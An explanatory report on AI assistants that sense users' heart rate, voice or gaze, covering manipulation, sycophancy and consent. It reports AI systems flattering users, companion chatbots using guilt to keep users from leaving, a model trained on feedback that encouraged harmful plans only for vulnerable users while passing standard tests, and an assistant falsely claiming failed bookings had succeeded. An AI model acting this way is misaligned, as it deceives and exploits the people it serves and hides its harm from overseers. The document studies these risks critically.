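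When a user's report conflicts with a sensor reading, a language model may resolve the conflict without anyone having chosen a rule. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) found that the format of the input systematically biases how models resolve these conflicts. Developers can't see this bias without examining the model's internal representations. MEM-STRESS, by contrast, had an explicit rule that gave priority to the user's account. Developers who write such a rule should still test it with the same conflict in several formats.

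### Three wordings of the same alert

In the email example, the assistant could present a heart rate of 96 in at least three ways.

| Wording | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "You're stressed. Leave this email until morning." | The user believes a wrong label, or resents it |
| Tentative observation | "Your heart rate is 96, and it's usually about 68 at this hour. Stress can do that, but so can coffee or good news." | The number causes worry, or the user hears only the word "stress" |
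| Open question | "How are you feeling about this email?" | The user doesn't know that a sensor prompted the question |

The verdict is quick to read and gives clear advice, which could be valuable in an emergency. But it uses the strongest wording for everyday stress, where the inference is weakest. The observation gives users something they can check, but the EmBot experts cautioned that too much hedging makes a message less useful. A user who receives several such messages a day may also start skipping the second half.

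An open question leaves the interpretation to the user, but a question like "Was it a stressful meeting?" suggests an answer almost as strongly as a statement would. Even a neutral question takes effort to answer, and if the assistant hides its reason for asking, the user may think it is responding only to their words.

For uncertain signals, Lee and Calvo suggest reporting heightened arousal, then letting the user choose between exercise, a meeting, excitement, anxiety and something else. For the email writer, plainer language would work better: "Your heart rate is higher than usual for this time of night. Do you know why?" This describes the signal without naming an emotion. If the writer answers "I've just had coffee", the assistant can go back to editing the email.

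## Can sensed states be used to manipulate people?

The assistant in the email example could detect that the writer's heart rate is high and, without telling the writer, use the reading to choose when to press an argument, offer a subscription or try to prolong the conversation. In one small experiment, a chatbot with hidden access to bodily signals was more persuasive than the same chatbot without it, although the signals themselves may not have been the reason.

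### Manipulation, persuasion, nudging and tact

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It usually exploits a weakness, such as guilt or a craving. They worry more about manipulation the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses. They use "persuasion" narrowly, to mean openly offering someone reasons or incentives and leaving the choice to that person. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. Coerced people know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in, but manipulated people may not know why they acted as they did.

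Influence can be manipulative even when it is well intended. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and agrees that they shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Their friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated the person, even though the person would endorse the result. A second group of friends, who openly display martinis in front of the person, have not manipulated them, because the person can see what these friends are doing.

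The same assistant could influence the email writer in any of these ways:

| What the assistant does | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| Mentions the high heart rate and suggests waiting until morning | Persuasion |
| Shows everyone who writes after 11 p.m. a "send at 8 a.m." button first | Nudge |
| Phrases its edits gently because the draft is angry | Tact |
| Asks needless questions about the draft until the writer's pulse falls | Well-meant manipulation |
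| Waits for a high pulse, then advertises a paid plan for winning disputes at work | Manipulation for profit |

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, and sensing can make an acceptable nudge manipulative. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the company sent messages urging them to stay because demand was high. Susser and colleagues do not consider these messages manipulative, because they were open and much the same for everyone. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to arrive when a driver had bills to pay. A company could use pulse or sleep data to time messages in a similar way.

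Tact is harder to separate from manipulation, because tactful people rarely say they are being tactful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague a test, since nobody knows everything that influences them. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions. Smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a frightening picture without knowing the psychology behind it. By the same reasoning, people expect a gentle reply to an angry draft, but few would assume that a chatbot had softened its tone because of their pulse. The softer tone may still be harmless if it only makes the exchange more pleasant, but it becomes manipulation if it is meant to change what the user does, and the user can't tell which it is from the reply.

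Intent is hard to establish for software. Susser and colleagues require someone to have intended the influence to be hidden, and a language model may have no intentions in the relevant sense. Because it is often hard to prove that an attempt at manipulation affected anyone's decision, they also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This definition could also help with software by letting outsiders judge a company's design without settling what goes on inside the model, even when the model learned the behaviour in training and nobody asked for it.

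The philosopher Anne Barnhill doesn't think manipulation has to be hidden, and she counts blatant guilt trips as an example. Susser and colleagues answer that if someone who recognises a guilt trip can't resist it, they are being coerced, and if they could resist but give in, they have simply acted for a bad reason. That seems too neat, since a tired or lonely person may recognise a guilt trip and still be swayed by it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) puts more weight on the exploitation of weaknesses. For sensing assistants, a workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses, usually unnoticed, and so bypasses their own judgement.

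### An argument with hidden sensing

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden signals make a chatbot more persuasive. They asked 24 people recruited through a university to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 20 statements on subjects such as AI ethics, education and the cost of living. Each person chose four topics on which they held a clear view, then put on a virtual-reality headset and discussed each topic aloud for six to eight minutes with a chatbot that argued the opposite side. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo and limited each reply to two sentences. After each conversation, participants rated the statement again and scored how persuasive the chatbot had been.

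The headset contained a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras, so participants could not tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was receiving data. In two of the four conversations, it received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their latest turn, along with their resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the data nor those instructions. Participants had one conversation of each kind before they learned about the sensing and one of each afterwards.

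| Result | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations after which opinion moved toward the chatbot's side | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations after which opinion did not change | 16 of 47 | 28 of 46 |
| Conversations after which opinion moved away | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Average share of the chatbot's replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

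While the sensing was hidden, it raised the persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval: 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, before and after disclosure, opinions shifted an average of 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with sensing than without it (0.06 to 1.07). This average excludes three individual conversations that began from a neutral rating and so had no opposite side.

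Halfway through, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The advantage in persuasiveness ratings then shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. But Wei and colleagues found no evidence that the effect on opinions also shrank. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "during the chat, I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

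If that pattern is real, telling people about sensing could make them think less of a chatbot's arguments without protecting them from its influence. The experiment can't establish this, because participants were always told at the midpoint and couldn't be made unaware again. Anything else that changed in the second half, such as boredom or familiarity with the chatbot, could have affected the ratings. However, the ratings dropped suddenly at the midpoint rather than gradually, which fits disclosure better than boredom. The result for opinions is less informative, because a study of 24 people could easily miss a real reduction.

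The study has other limitations. Participants were all between 18 and 40, each conversation was about a different topic, and they gave their new opinions immediately afterward, so the shifts may not have lasted. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. A current model might make better use of the signals, or it might argue so well without them that they would add little.

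### Did the signals matter?

The two versions of the chatbot differed in their instructions as well as their data. Telling a model to assess its opponent and choose a tone might make it more persuasive even if the numbers it received were meaningless.

A pilot test by Wei and colleagues separated the two ingredients, but only for the wording of replies. Four researchers compared replies without knowing which setup produced them and judged whether each reply adapted to the person's emotion.

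| What the model received | Judgements that found adaptation to emotion |
|---|---|
| Signals and an instruction to use them | 251 of 252 |
| The instruction only | 38 of 252 |
| Signals only | 7 of 252 |
| Neither | 18 of 252 |

The instruction evidently had little effect on the model's wording without some data, but the data may not have needed to be accurate. If a model is told that someone's heart rate has varied a lot, it may write as if the person were unsettled, even if the figure was randomly generated. The judges also didn't assess whether the adapted replies were more persuasive.

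Another possible explanation is the chatbot's style. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions, and conversations were slightly shorter. If this style is what persuaded participants, a developer could get the same result by telling an ordinary chatbot to sound confident. Wei and colleagues do not resolve this. Researchers could test it by repeating the experiment with a third version that has the same instructions as the sensing version but receives another person's signals.

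### Why inaccurate sensing can still do harm

An assistant with a sensor too crude to help people might still manipulate them, even though it would struggle to exploit anger or excitement if it couldn't tell them apart. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the chatbot became more persuasive although nobody had shown that its inferences were correct. The headset reported heart rate only once a second, which is too coarse to calculate HRV. If the signals contributed nothing, the instructions to infer a state and act on it were enough to make the chatbot more persuasive, and a maker could add those instructions to any assistant with a sensor, however poor.

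A manipulator can also tolerate more mistakes than a helper can. With the hypothetical stress detector described earlier, only 23% of alerts were correct for a user who was stressed 5% of the time. About three in four interruptions from a wellbeing assistant that relied on it would be needless, and many people would turn the assistant off. Advertisements shown at random would reach this user under stress 5% of the time, so an advertiser who used the detector to time them would be more than four times as likely to do so. The user would see the mistimed ones as ordinary advertisements.

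A real watch would give the advertiser much less than this, since the Garmin stress score hardly tracked what students said they felt. Stress also doesn't necessarily make people easier to sell to. Low accuracy limits some kinds of manipulation, particularly those that depend on knowing exactly what a person feels. But a company can still profit from a weak signal by using it on millions of people, if most of the errors go unnoticed.

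### Personalised political messages

Much larger experiments suggest that knowing more about a person adds little to a chatbot's power to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed an issue with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again.

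Some models received personal information about the participants. In the simplest version, the prompt contained the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it. In others, the researchers also used details such as age, gender and political party to train the model, or to train a second model that chose the most promising reply. Personalisation made the conversations 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

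Other changes made far more difference. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies added 2.3 points for open-source models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who wants to manipulate voters may find it easier to have a chatbot produce many dubious claims than to sense voters' physiological or emotional states.

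Compared with these results, the effect Wei and colleagues report looks implausibly large. A shift of 0.57 on a seven-point scale is about 9.5% of the range, roughly 22 times the average gain from personalisation in the UK experiments. It is also about as large as the full effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 9 to 12 points depending on the version. The comparison is rough because the scales and topics differ. But small studies that find an effect often overestimate it, and a larger repeat of the headset experiment would probably find a smaller effect.

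The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models facts that stayed the same throughout the conversation, whereas a pulse can change after each argument and may help show which one worked. Evidence on personal profiles is also mixed. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic information about its opponents. It may also be harder to change people's minds about political questions than to persuade them to buy something or stay online a little longer.

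### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, already make emotional appeals to users who are trying to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat with six popular apps as a user and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app and counted a reply as manipulative if it used a tactic such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint at something the user would miss.

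Such tactics appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. None of its replies used these tactics, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to behave this way. The audit can't show whether the other companies built these tactics into their products or the models learned them in training.

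De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied Jessie's reply, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Negative reactions among those who wrote back |
|---|---|---|---|
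| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 4% |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 33% |
| Complains that the user hasn't given it an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 11% |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 6% |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 21% |

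Every appeal kept people longer than the polite goodbye. Curiosity and anger helped explain why, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Among those who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, even after the chatbot pretended to grab them. The participants were paid and had met Jessie 15 minutes earlier, and the most effective message kept them for only about a minute and a half. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

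Promising "one more thing" worked best and annoyed people least, which supports Susser and colleagues' emphasis on hidden influence. A plea not to leave is obviously an attempt to keep the user, but "one more thing" sounds like ordinary conversation. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics can make people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others, especially when the language is needy or coercive. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to avoid clumsy appeals than subtle ones.

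The experiment involved no sensors because the chatbot could act when the user said goodbye. But in three sets of real conversations with other chatbots, users said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time. An app that detected signs of fading interest in a user's voice or pulse could make its appeal before the user had decided to leave, and the user would have no obvious reason to connect the appeal with their fading interest. It is unknown whether sensors can detect that moment well enough.

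### Facebook and insecure teenagers

The best-known accusation that a company offered to exploit people's emotional states concerns a leaked Facebook document, which *The Australian* reported on in May 2017. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* says the 23-page document explained how the company could tell when people as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed" by analysing what they posted and whom they interacted with. Advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017) reports that the analysis used data from more than six million young people.

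In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article's premise misleading and said it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said an Australian researcher had analyzed anonymous data about groups to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had bypassed its review process.

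Susser and colleagues consider the practice described in the document manipulative "beyond any doubt". It targets individuals, is designed to exploit their insecurity, and gives teenagers little chance of knowing why they saw a particular advertisement at that moment. They leave open whether Facebook actually did it.

Later disclosures cast doubt on the denial without disproving it. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, and quoted messages in which employees discussed how to respond to the article. Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or mood. Its deputy privacy chief answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." This could mean that Facebook did target people that way, or that the two men didn't know enough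 to rule it out. Grassley also repeated an allegation by the whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams that when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, advertisers would target her with beauty products and weight-loss supplements.

In a follow-up letter, reproduced by Chuck Grassley's office in *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), the senators write that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages. They also cite a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 on the emotional triggers that lead them to spread content from brands. The senators say the study appears to contradict the company's denial, but it is weaker evidence than the messages, since a company can study teenagers' emotional triggers without selling a tool to target them by mood. In July 2026, Grassley wrote that Meta had still not fully answered the questions in the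 first letter.

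## What happens if an assistant is trained on users' emotional reactions?

An assistant can become manipulative even if nobody designs it that way. If a company trains it to leave users calmer or happier, the training will reinforce whatever has that effect, and flattery often does.

### Signals as context and signals as reward

In the email example, the heart rate of 96 is context. It enters the model's input with the draft and affects that conversation but does not change the model. Hume's voice product worked this way when developers connected it to another company's language model. According to Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ*, software turned measurements of the user's vocal expression into text and sent them to that model with the transcript. Wei and colleagues also gave their chatbot heart rate and pupil size only as context.

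A reward is a score that developers use in training to make some replies more likely than others. Training on measured calm would work like this:

1. The assistant replies to a distressed user.
2. A sensor measures the user's state shortly before and after the reply.
3. Software converts the change into a score, such as +2 for a large drop in heart rate.
4. The developer compares that score with the scores of other replies to the same or similar messages.
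5. An algorithm adjusts the model so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely.
6. The cycle repeats over many thousands of conversations.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same cycle of writing, scoring and updating for ChatGPT, with rewards for qualities including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

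How the reactions are scored matters. *MICA* (2026), which trains models for long emotional-support conversations, rewards the change in a simulated user's state, because scoring the state itself would give too much credit to a poor reply that reached someone already in a good mood. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each turn that leaves a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, "regardless of the final outcome", but evaluates models only on how whole conversations turn out.

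If an assistant receives a user's pulse as context, the developer can write down how it should respond to a fast one, and an auditor can read that instruction. But when users' reactions are the training reward, the developer specifies only the desired result, and training finds the replies that produce it. What the model learns from those reactions also affects everyone who uses it, including people who have switched off their sensors or never worn one.

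### Which systems have learned from reactions?

Researchers have trained software on facial reactions for about a decade. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used viewers' expressions to improve a program that draws sketches, and cites a 2016 system whose reward combined valence and engagement, both detected from faces. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people taught a software agent by pressing keys while a camera recorded their faces. Those who knew that their expressions would count as feedback tended to exaggerate them, which made the expressions easier to interpret but also more like deliberate ratings than involuntary reactions.

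Recent work on language models often replaces the person with a second model that plays a user. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores the simulated user's next emotion as +1, 0 or −1 and compares alternative replies to the same message. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had the simulated user produce a mood score from 0 to 100 after each reply and used the final score as the reward. After this training, a small open model's score on a test with the same kind of simulated user rose from 13.3 to 79.2.

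Praise and empathy became much more common in that model's replies, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move towards genuine empathy, and they call advice and problem analysis "low-effort shortcuts". But advice might be the useful part of a reply to someone whose colleague has taken credit for their work. In the best version, the little advice the model gave improved the simulated user's mood more after training than before. The experiment can't show which replies would have served a real person better, because simulated users have no life after the conversation.

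Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, learned from 3.1 million messages that users sent to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. For each turn, the chatbot wrote 20 possible replies, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired response from the user. This method doesn't retrain the chatbot, but it favours the same kinds of reply that training it on a reward would.

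| What the classifier tried to get | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Insincere replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original chatbot) | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| Any further message from the user | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21% |
| A joyful message of at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | 22.5% |

Aiming for joy clearly worked better than aiming to keep people talking, and human judges preferred the joy version to the original. The small rise in insincerity may be due to chance. Pang and colleagues caution that a chatbot avoiding controversy might also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

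Among companies, Hume AI made the clearest claim to train on emotional reactions. *Emotional intelligence for any application*, its undated product page, says the voice interface "learns from users' reactions" by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction. Alan Cowen, the company's founder, said in an October interview that Hume trained its model "to prefer to do things that evoke positive responses" (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 843 transcript*, 2025). Neither source specifies how much of the reward came from customers' voices.

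Hume has since closed that interface. Hume AI's *Audio Decisions API* describes a newer product that estimates how human raters would answer questions about a recording. Another company could use those estimates as a reward, but they would reflect raters' likely judgements rather than the user's reaction. OpenAI's published accounts of ChatGPT's training in 2025 mention thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not tone of voice or bodily signals.

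### Two replies to the same distress

Suppose the email writer tells the assistant how furious they are. In reply A, the assistant helps them work out how to show who wrote the report and raise the matter with their manager. In reply B, it tells them they are brilliant and their colleague is jealous, then offers a joke. The numbers below are invented and use the same scale.

| Reply | Measured calm ten minutes later | Benefit a month later |
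|---|---|---|
| A: addresses the cause | +1 | +3 |
| B: flatters and distracts | +2 | 0 |

If the reward is measured calm, the average score is 1.5. Reply B scores half a point above average and Reply A half a point below, so training makes flattery more likely. This will happen even with a perfectly accurate sensor, because the error is treating calm as the goal.

Now suppose the user reports a month later how much the conversation helped, and that report is the reward. If it matches the benefit in the table, the average is again 1.5, but Reply A is now 1.5 points above it and Reply B is 1.5 points below. Training therefore favours Reply A, which dealt with the problem.

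The better reward takes a month to arrive. By then the developer may have changed the model, and the user may have had fifty more conversations, gone on holiday and started working for a new manager. This makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from one reply, so the developer needs far more conversations to detect an effect of the same size.

Most of the reports would also be missing. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 1% to 3% of users gave feedback such as a thumbs-up. Suppose 2% answer the later survey, and the developer adds their answers to the calm score. Reply A then averages 1.06 (1 + 2% of 3), and Reply B still averages 2. Reply A scores higher only if more than a third of users respond. The developer could count each answer 50 times to make up for the missing ones, but a few odd answers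 could then push the training in the wrong direction.

The people who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. Reply B's average benefit could be 0 because half its users gain 3 points and the other half lose 3 after a quarrel at work. If those who lose points stop using the assistant and never see the survey, Reply B appears to be worth +3, the same as Reply A.

### Learning whom to flatter

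Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to treat users differently according to what each will reward. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, even though the model had already undergone safety training.

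In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but 2% gave them for encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% from background details, such as signs of heavy dependence on the chatbot, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sound advice. This is manipulation, although no developer had asked for it.

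Mixing in safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired with an assistant whose booking tool kept failing. Instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models, and they showed none in the therapy model that targeted 2% of users.

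This early result came from simulated users and models that are now old. The ratings were also explicit, so the experiment doesn't show that training on a user's pulse would have the same effect. It could be worse, because a user who knows that a flattering answer is bad for them can refuse to give it a thumbs-up but can't decide not to calm down.

Later evidence partly supports this. Wang and colleagues trained a model whose results show that an emotional reward can greatly change a chatbot's style, but they did not show that it makes the chatbot single out vulnerable people. OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that rewarding what users like can contribute to sycophancy in a widely deployed product.

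### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to withdraw the update completely, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

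The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, so it would have served our email writer badly.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user ratings.

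OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called that "the wrong call".

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is the same change of reward as in the two-reply example, and it has the same drawbacks. If OpenAI had waited to survey its trial users a month later, it would have had to delay the update by a month.

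None of this involved sensing. But a calm or cheerful reaction seconds after a reply is an even more short-term signal than a rating, because users at least have a moment to think before giving one.

### Cowen's case for rewarding long-term wellbeing

Cowen accepts much of this criticism but still wants to train on emotion. In the 2022 essay *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Cowen argued that many algorithms already affect people's feelings while pursuing other goals, such as increasing time spent in an app. A social media feed may treat anger as desirable engagement, but Cowen wants it to treat anger as a sign that something has gone wrong.

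In the 2025 interview, Cowen blamed sycophancy on "optimizing for signals that are too shallow". Hume's answer was to add more signals over longer periods, including whether people express happiness, report being happy and are healthier. Someone who falls in love with a chatbot and withdraws from friends might seem happy in every conversation, but a measure of long-term wellbeing should show the harm.

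Cowen has had a commercial interest in this argument, since Hume sold tools for measuring expression. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (January 2026) reported that Cowen and several engineers were joining Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as part of a licensing agreement. The argument could still be right, and the two-reply example supports its central point that a reward capturing the later benefit selects the better reply.

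Cowen acknowledged that the long-term data needed for that reward is hard to collect. He said that, as a substitute, Hume had other people listen to conversations, with permission, and judge whether they were good for the user. He said people were "pretty good at that", but gave no figures in the interview. Listeners may well catch an obvious case, such as a user falling in love with a bot, but they hear only the conversation, so they can't know whether the email writer's talk with the manager went well.

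The substitute also brings back human ratings. When Hume launched the voice interface in 2024, it complained that "superficial human ratings" guided existing AI systems, as Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming* reported. But an outside listener is at least harder to flatter than the user, and for this purpose that may matter more than access to the user's feelings.

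### Could reactions reveal what ratings miss?

Training on emotional reactions might also reduce sycophancy. Few users rate replies, and some of those who do may be too polite or hurried to be candid. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to gushing praise might sigh while reading it. Training could discourage such praise if software could detect the sigh.

Chang and colleagues provide the closest support. They recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 online workers questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics. In 55% of cases, a model that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred, which is barely better than guessing. Adding the recordings raised this to 64%. People's behaviour while reading thus contains information that the text doesn't, although much of it came from the mouse and concerned attention more than emotion. The model learned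 to predict preferences that the workers had stated, so the result can't show that behaviour reveals displeasure they didn't report.

The argument works only if people dislike flattery in a way that a sensor can detect. Many people enjoy flattery, at least for a while, and may frown more at a correct but unwelcome answer. Brain signals could have the same problem. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) examines whether scalp electrodes can track mental effort and agreement during a conversation, with the aim of using the results as feedback for AI. An assistant rewarded for agreement would have a strong incentive to tell people what they already think.

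A useful experiment would use replies that users had rated highly, including some made deliberately sycophantic, for instance by endorsing a plan with a serious flaw. Researchers would record users' reactions and ask them a month later whether the advice had helped. The argument would gain support if signs of displeasure predicted later regret even among replies that got a thumbs-up, and would fail if users were calmest after the replies they came to regret.

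If the signals passed that test, researchers could train three copies of a model: one on ratings alone, one on ratings plus real reactions, and one on ratings plus reactions shuffled between conversations. The copy with real reactions should be less sycophantic than the other two and leave its users better off a month later. They would need to check results separately for lonely or dependent users, because Williams and colleagues found that an average can hide harm to 2% of people.

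## Can users consent, and who else can use the data?

Recording a user's sighs to train a model, or reading their pulse to adjust a reply, is easier to defend if the user has agreed. Lawyers and ethicists generally treat consent as valid when people have the relevant information, understand it, are free to refuse and can withdraw. All four conditions are harder to meet when an assistant senses a user's state than when it only reads what they type.

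### What users agree to

A company that lists its sensors and features still can't list everything someone might later infer from the data. Suppose a user shares their resting heart rate to plan a training schedule. Resting heart rate rises with infections, heavy drinking and pregnancy, and a year later a more capable model might recognise any of these in the same records. A language model can make such inferences without any new feature, so even a user who had read the feature list carefully wouldn't know about them.

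People also misunderstand what the sensors measure. Hollis and colleagues found that many expect an objective reading of their emotions. But someone who turns on "stress detection" is sharing a measure of arousal that a company calls stress. Even people who know about the sensing may not be able to tell how it affects a reply, as one participant in the headset experiment found.

Users have less control over what they reveal through a sensor than through typing, because they decide once to wear it and it then collects readings they would have kept private along with those they don't mind sharing. They can take off a smartwatch, but they also lose its step count and alarm, and a gap in the record late at night may itself be informative.

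If users must give up the whole assistant to keep their pulse private, agreeing to sensing mostly shows that they wanted the assistant. They have a real choice only if the company offers an unsensed mode, in which the assistant still works but receives no signals about their state and no instructions to act on them.

A user who withdraws consent can stop future readings by disconnecting the watch, but past readings may survive in a summary of an old conversation, in another company's copy or in what a model learned during training. A court can also block deletion. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The requirement covered new conversations until that September.

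### Consent given on a calm day

Ordinary consent forms don't handle timing well. The email writer probably set up the watch on a quiet day while thinking about sleep and step counts. The same setting applies on the night a relationship ends, when the readings are most revealing and the user is least likely to look for a privacy menu.

Some people want this arrangement. While well, someone with bipolar disorder might ask an assistant to mention it if they sleep very little for several nights, because they know they won't welcome the question then. Psychiatric advance directives, in which patients state how they want others to treat them in a future crisis, rest on the same idea. Unlike the email writer, who just accepted a default, the person with bipolar disorder chose the purpose with the bad nights in mind. Even so, the assistant should normally follow a later request to stop, because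 it can't reliably distinguish a crisis from a change of mind.

### Children and people who depend on a service

Parents usually consent for young children, but a teenager may want to hide a feeling from a parent more than from anyone else. If parents turn on mood tracking for a nine-year-old, the child could reach adulthood with a nine-year emotional record and never have agreed to it. Excluding children altogether would deprive some autistic children of alerts like those of the Anxiety Meter, which may help them calm themselves. A device could keep some of that benefit by showing the alert to the child and storing nothing, so no parent, school or company would need to see the data.

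Adults who depend on a service can also find it hard to say no. An older person's fall detector might come bundled with mood tracking, and someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may have nobody else to talk to. Both could formally refuse, but the lonelier or more dependent they are, the more they would lose by refusing, and the more a company could learn from the readings.

### Renewing consent and limiting it to a purpose

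A defender of sensing could reply that these are problems with badly designed consent. An assistant could ask separately about each purpose, let permissions expire and treat anything the user hasn't named as forbidden, so the company would no longer have to predict every inference. A user might let the assistant use their sleep data to plan workouts, but not when they write to colleagues, and require it to ask again before inferring anything new. Some medical research projects already use a version of this, called dynamic consent, in which participants can change their permissions as a study develops.

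The reply is good, but it has practical limits. People who see many requests stop reading them, as they do with cookie banners, so an assistant should ask again only when the purpose or the recipient changes. Software also needs to enforce any promise about purpose. Telling a model to disregard sleep data already in its input is a weak safeguard. It is safer to leave that data out of the input when the user is writing to a colleague.

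Even perfect requests would do nothing for people who can't afford to refuse, or for people nearby whom nobody asked.

### Two accounts of what is wrong with unwanted sensing

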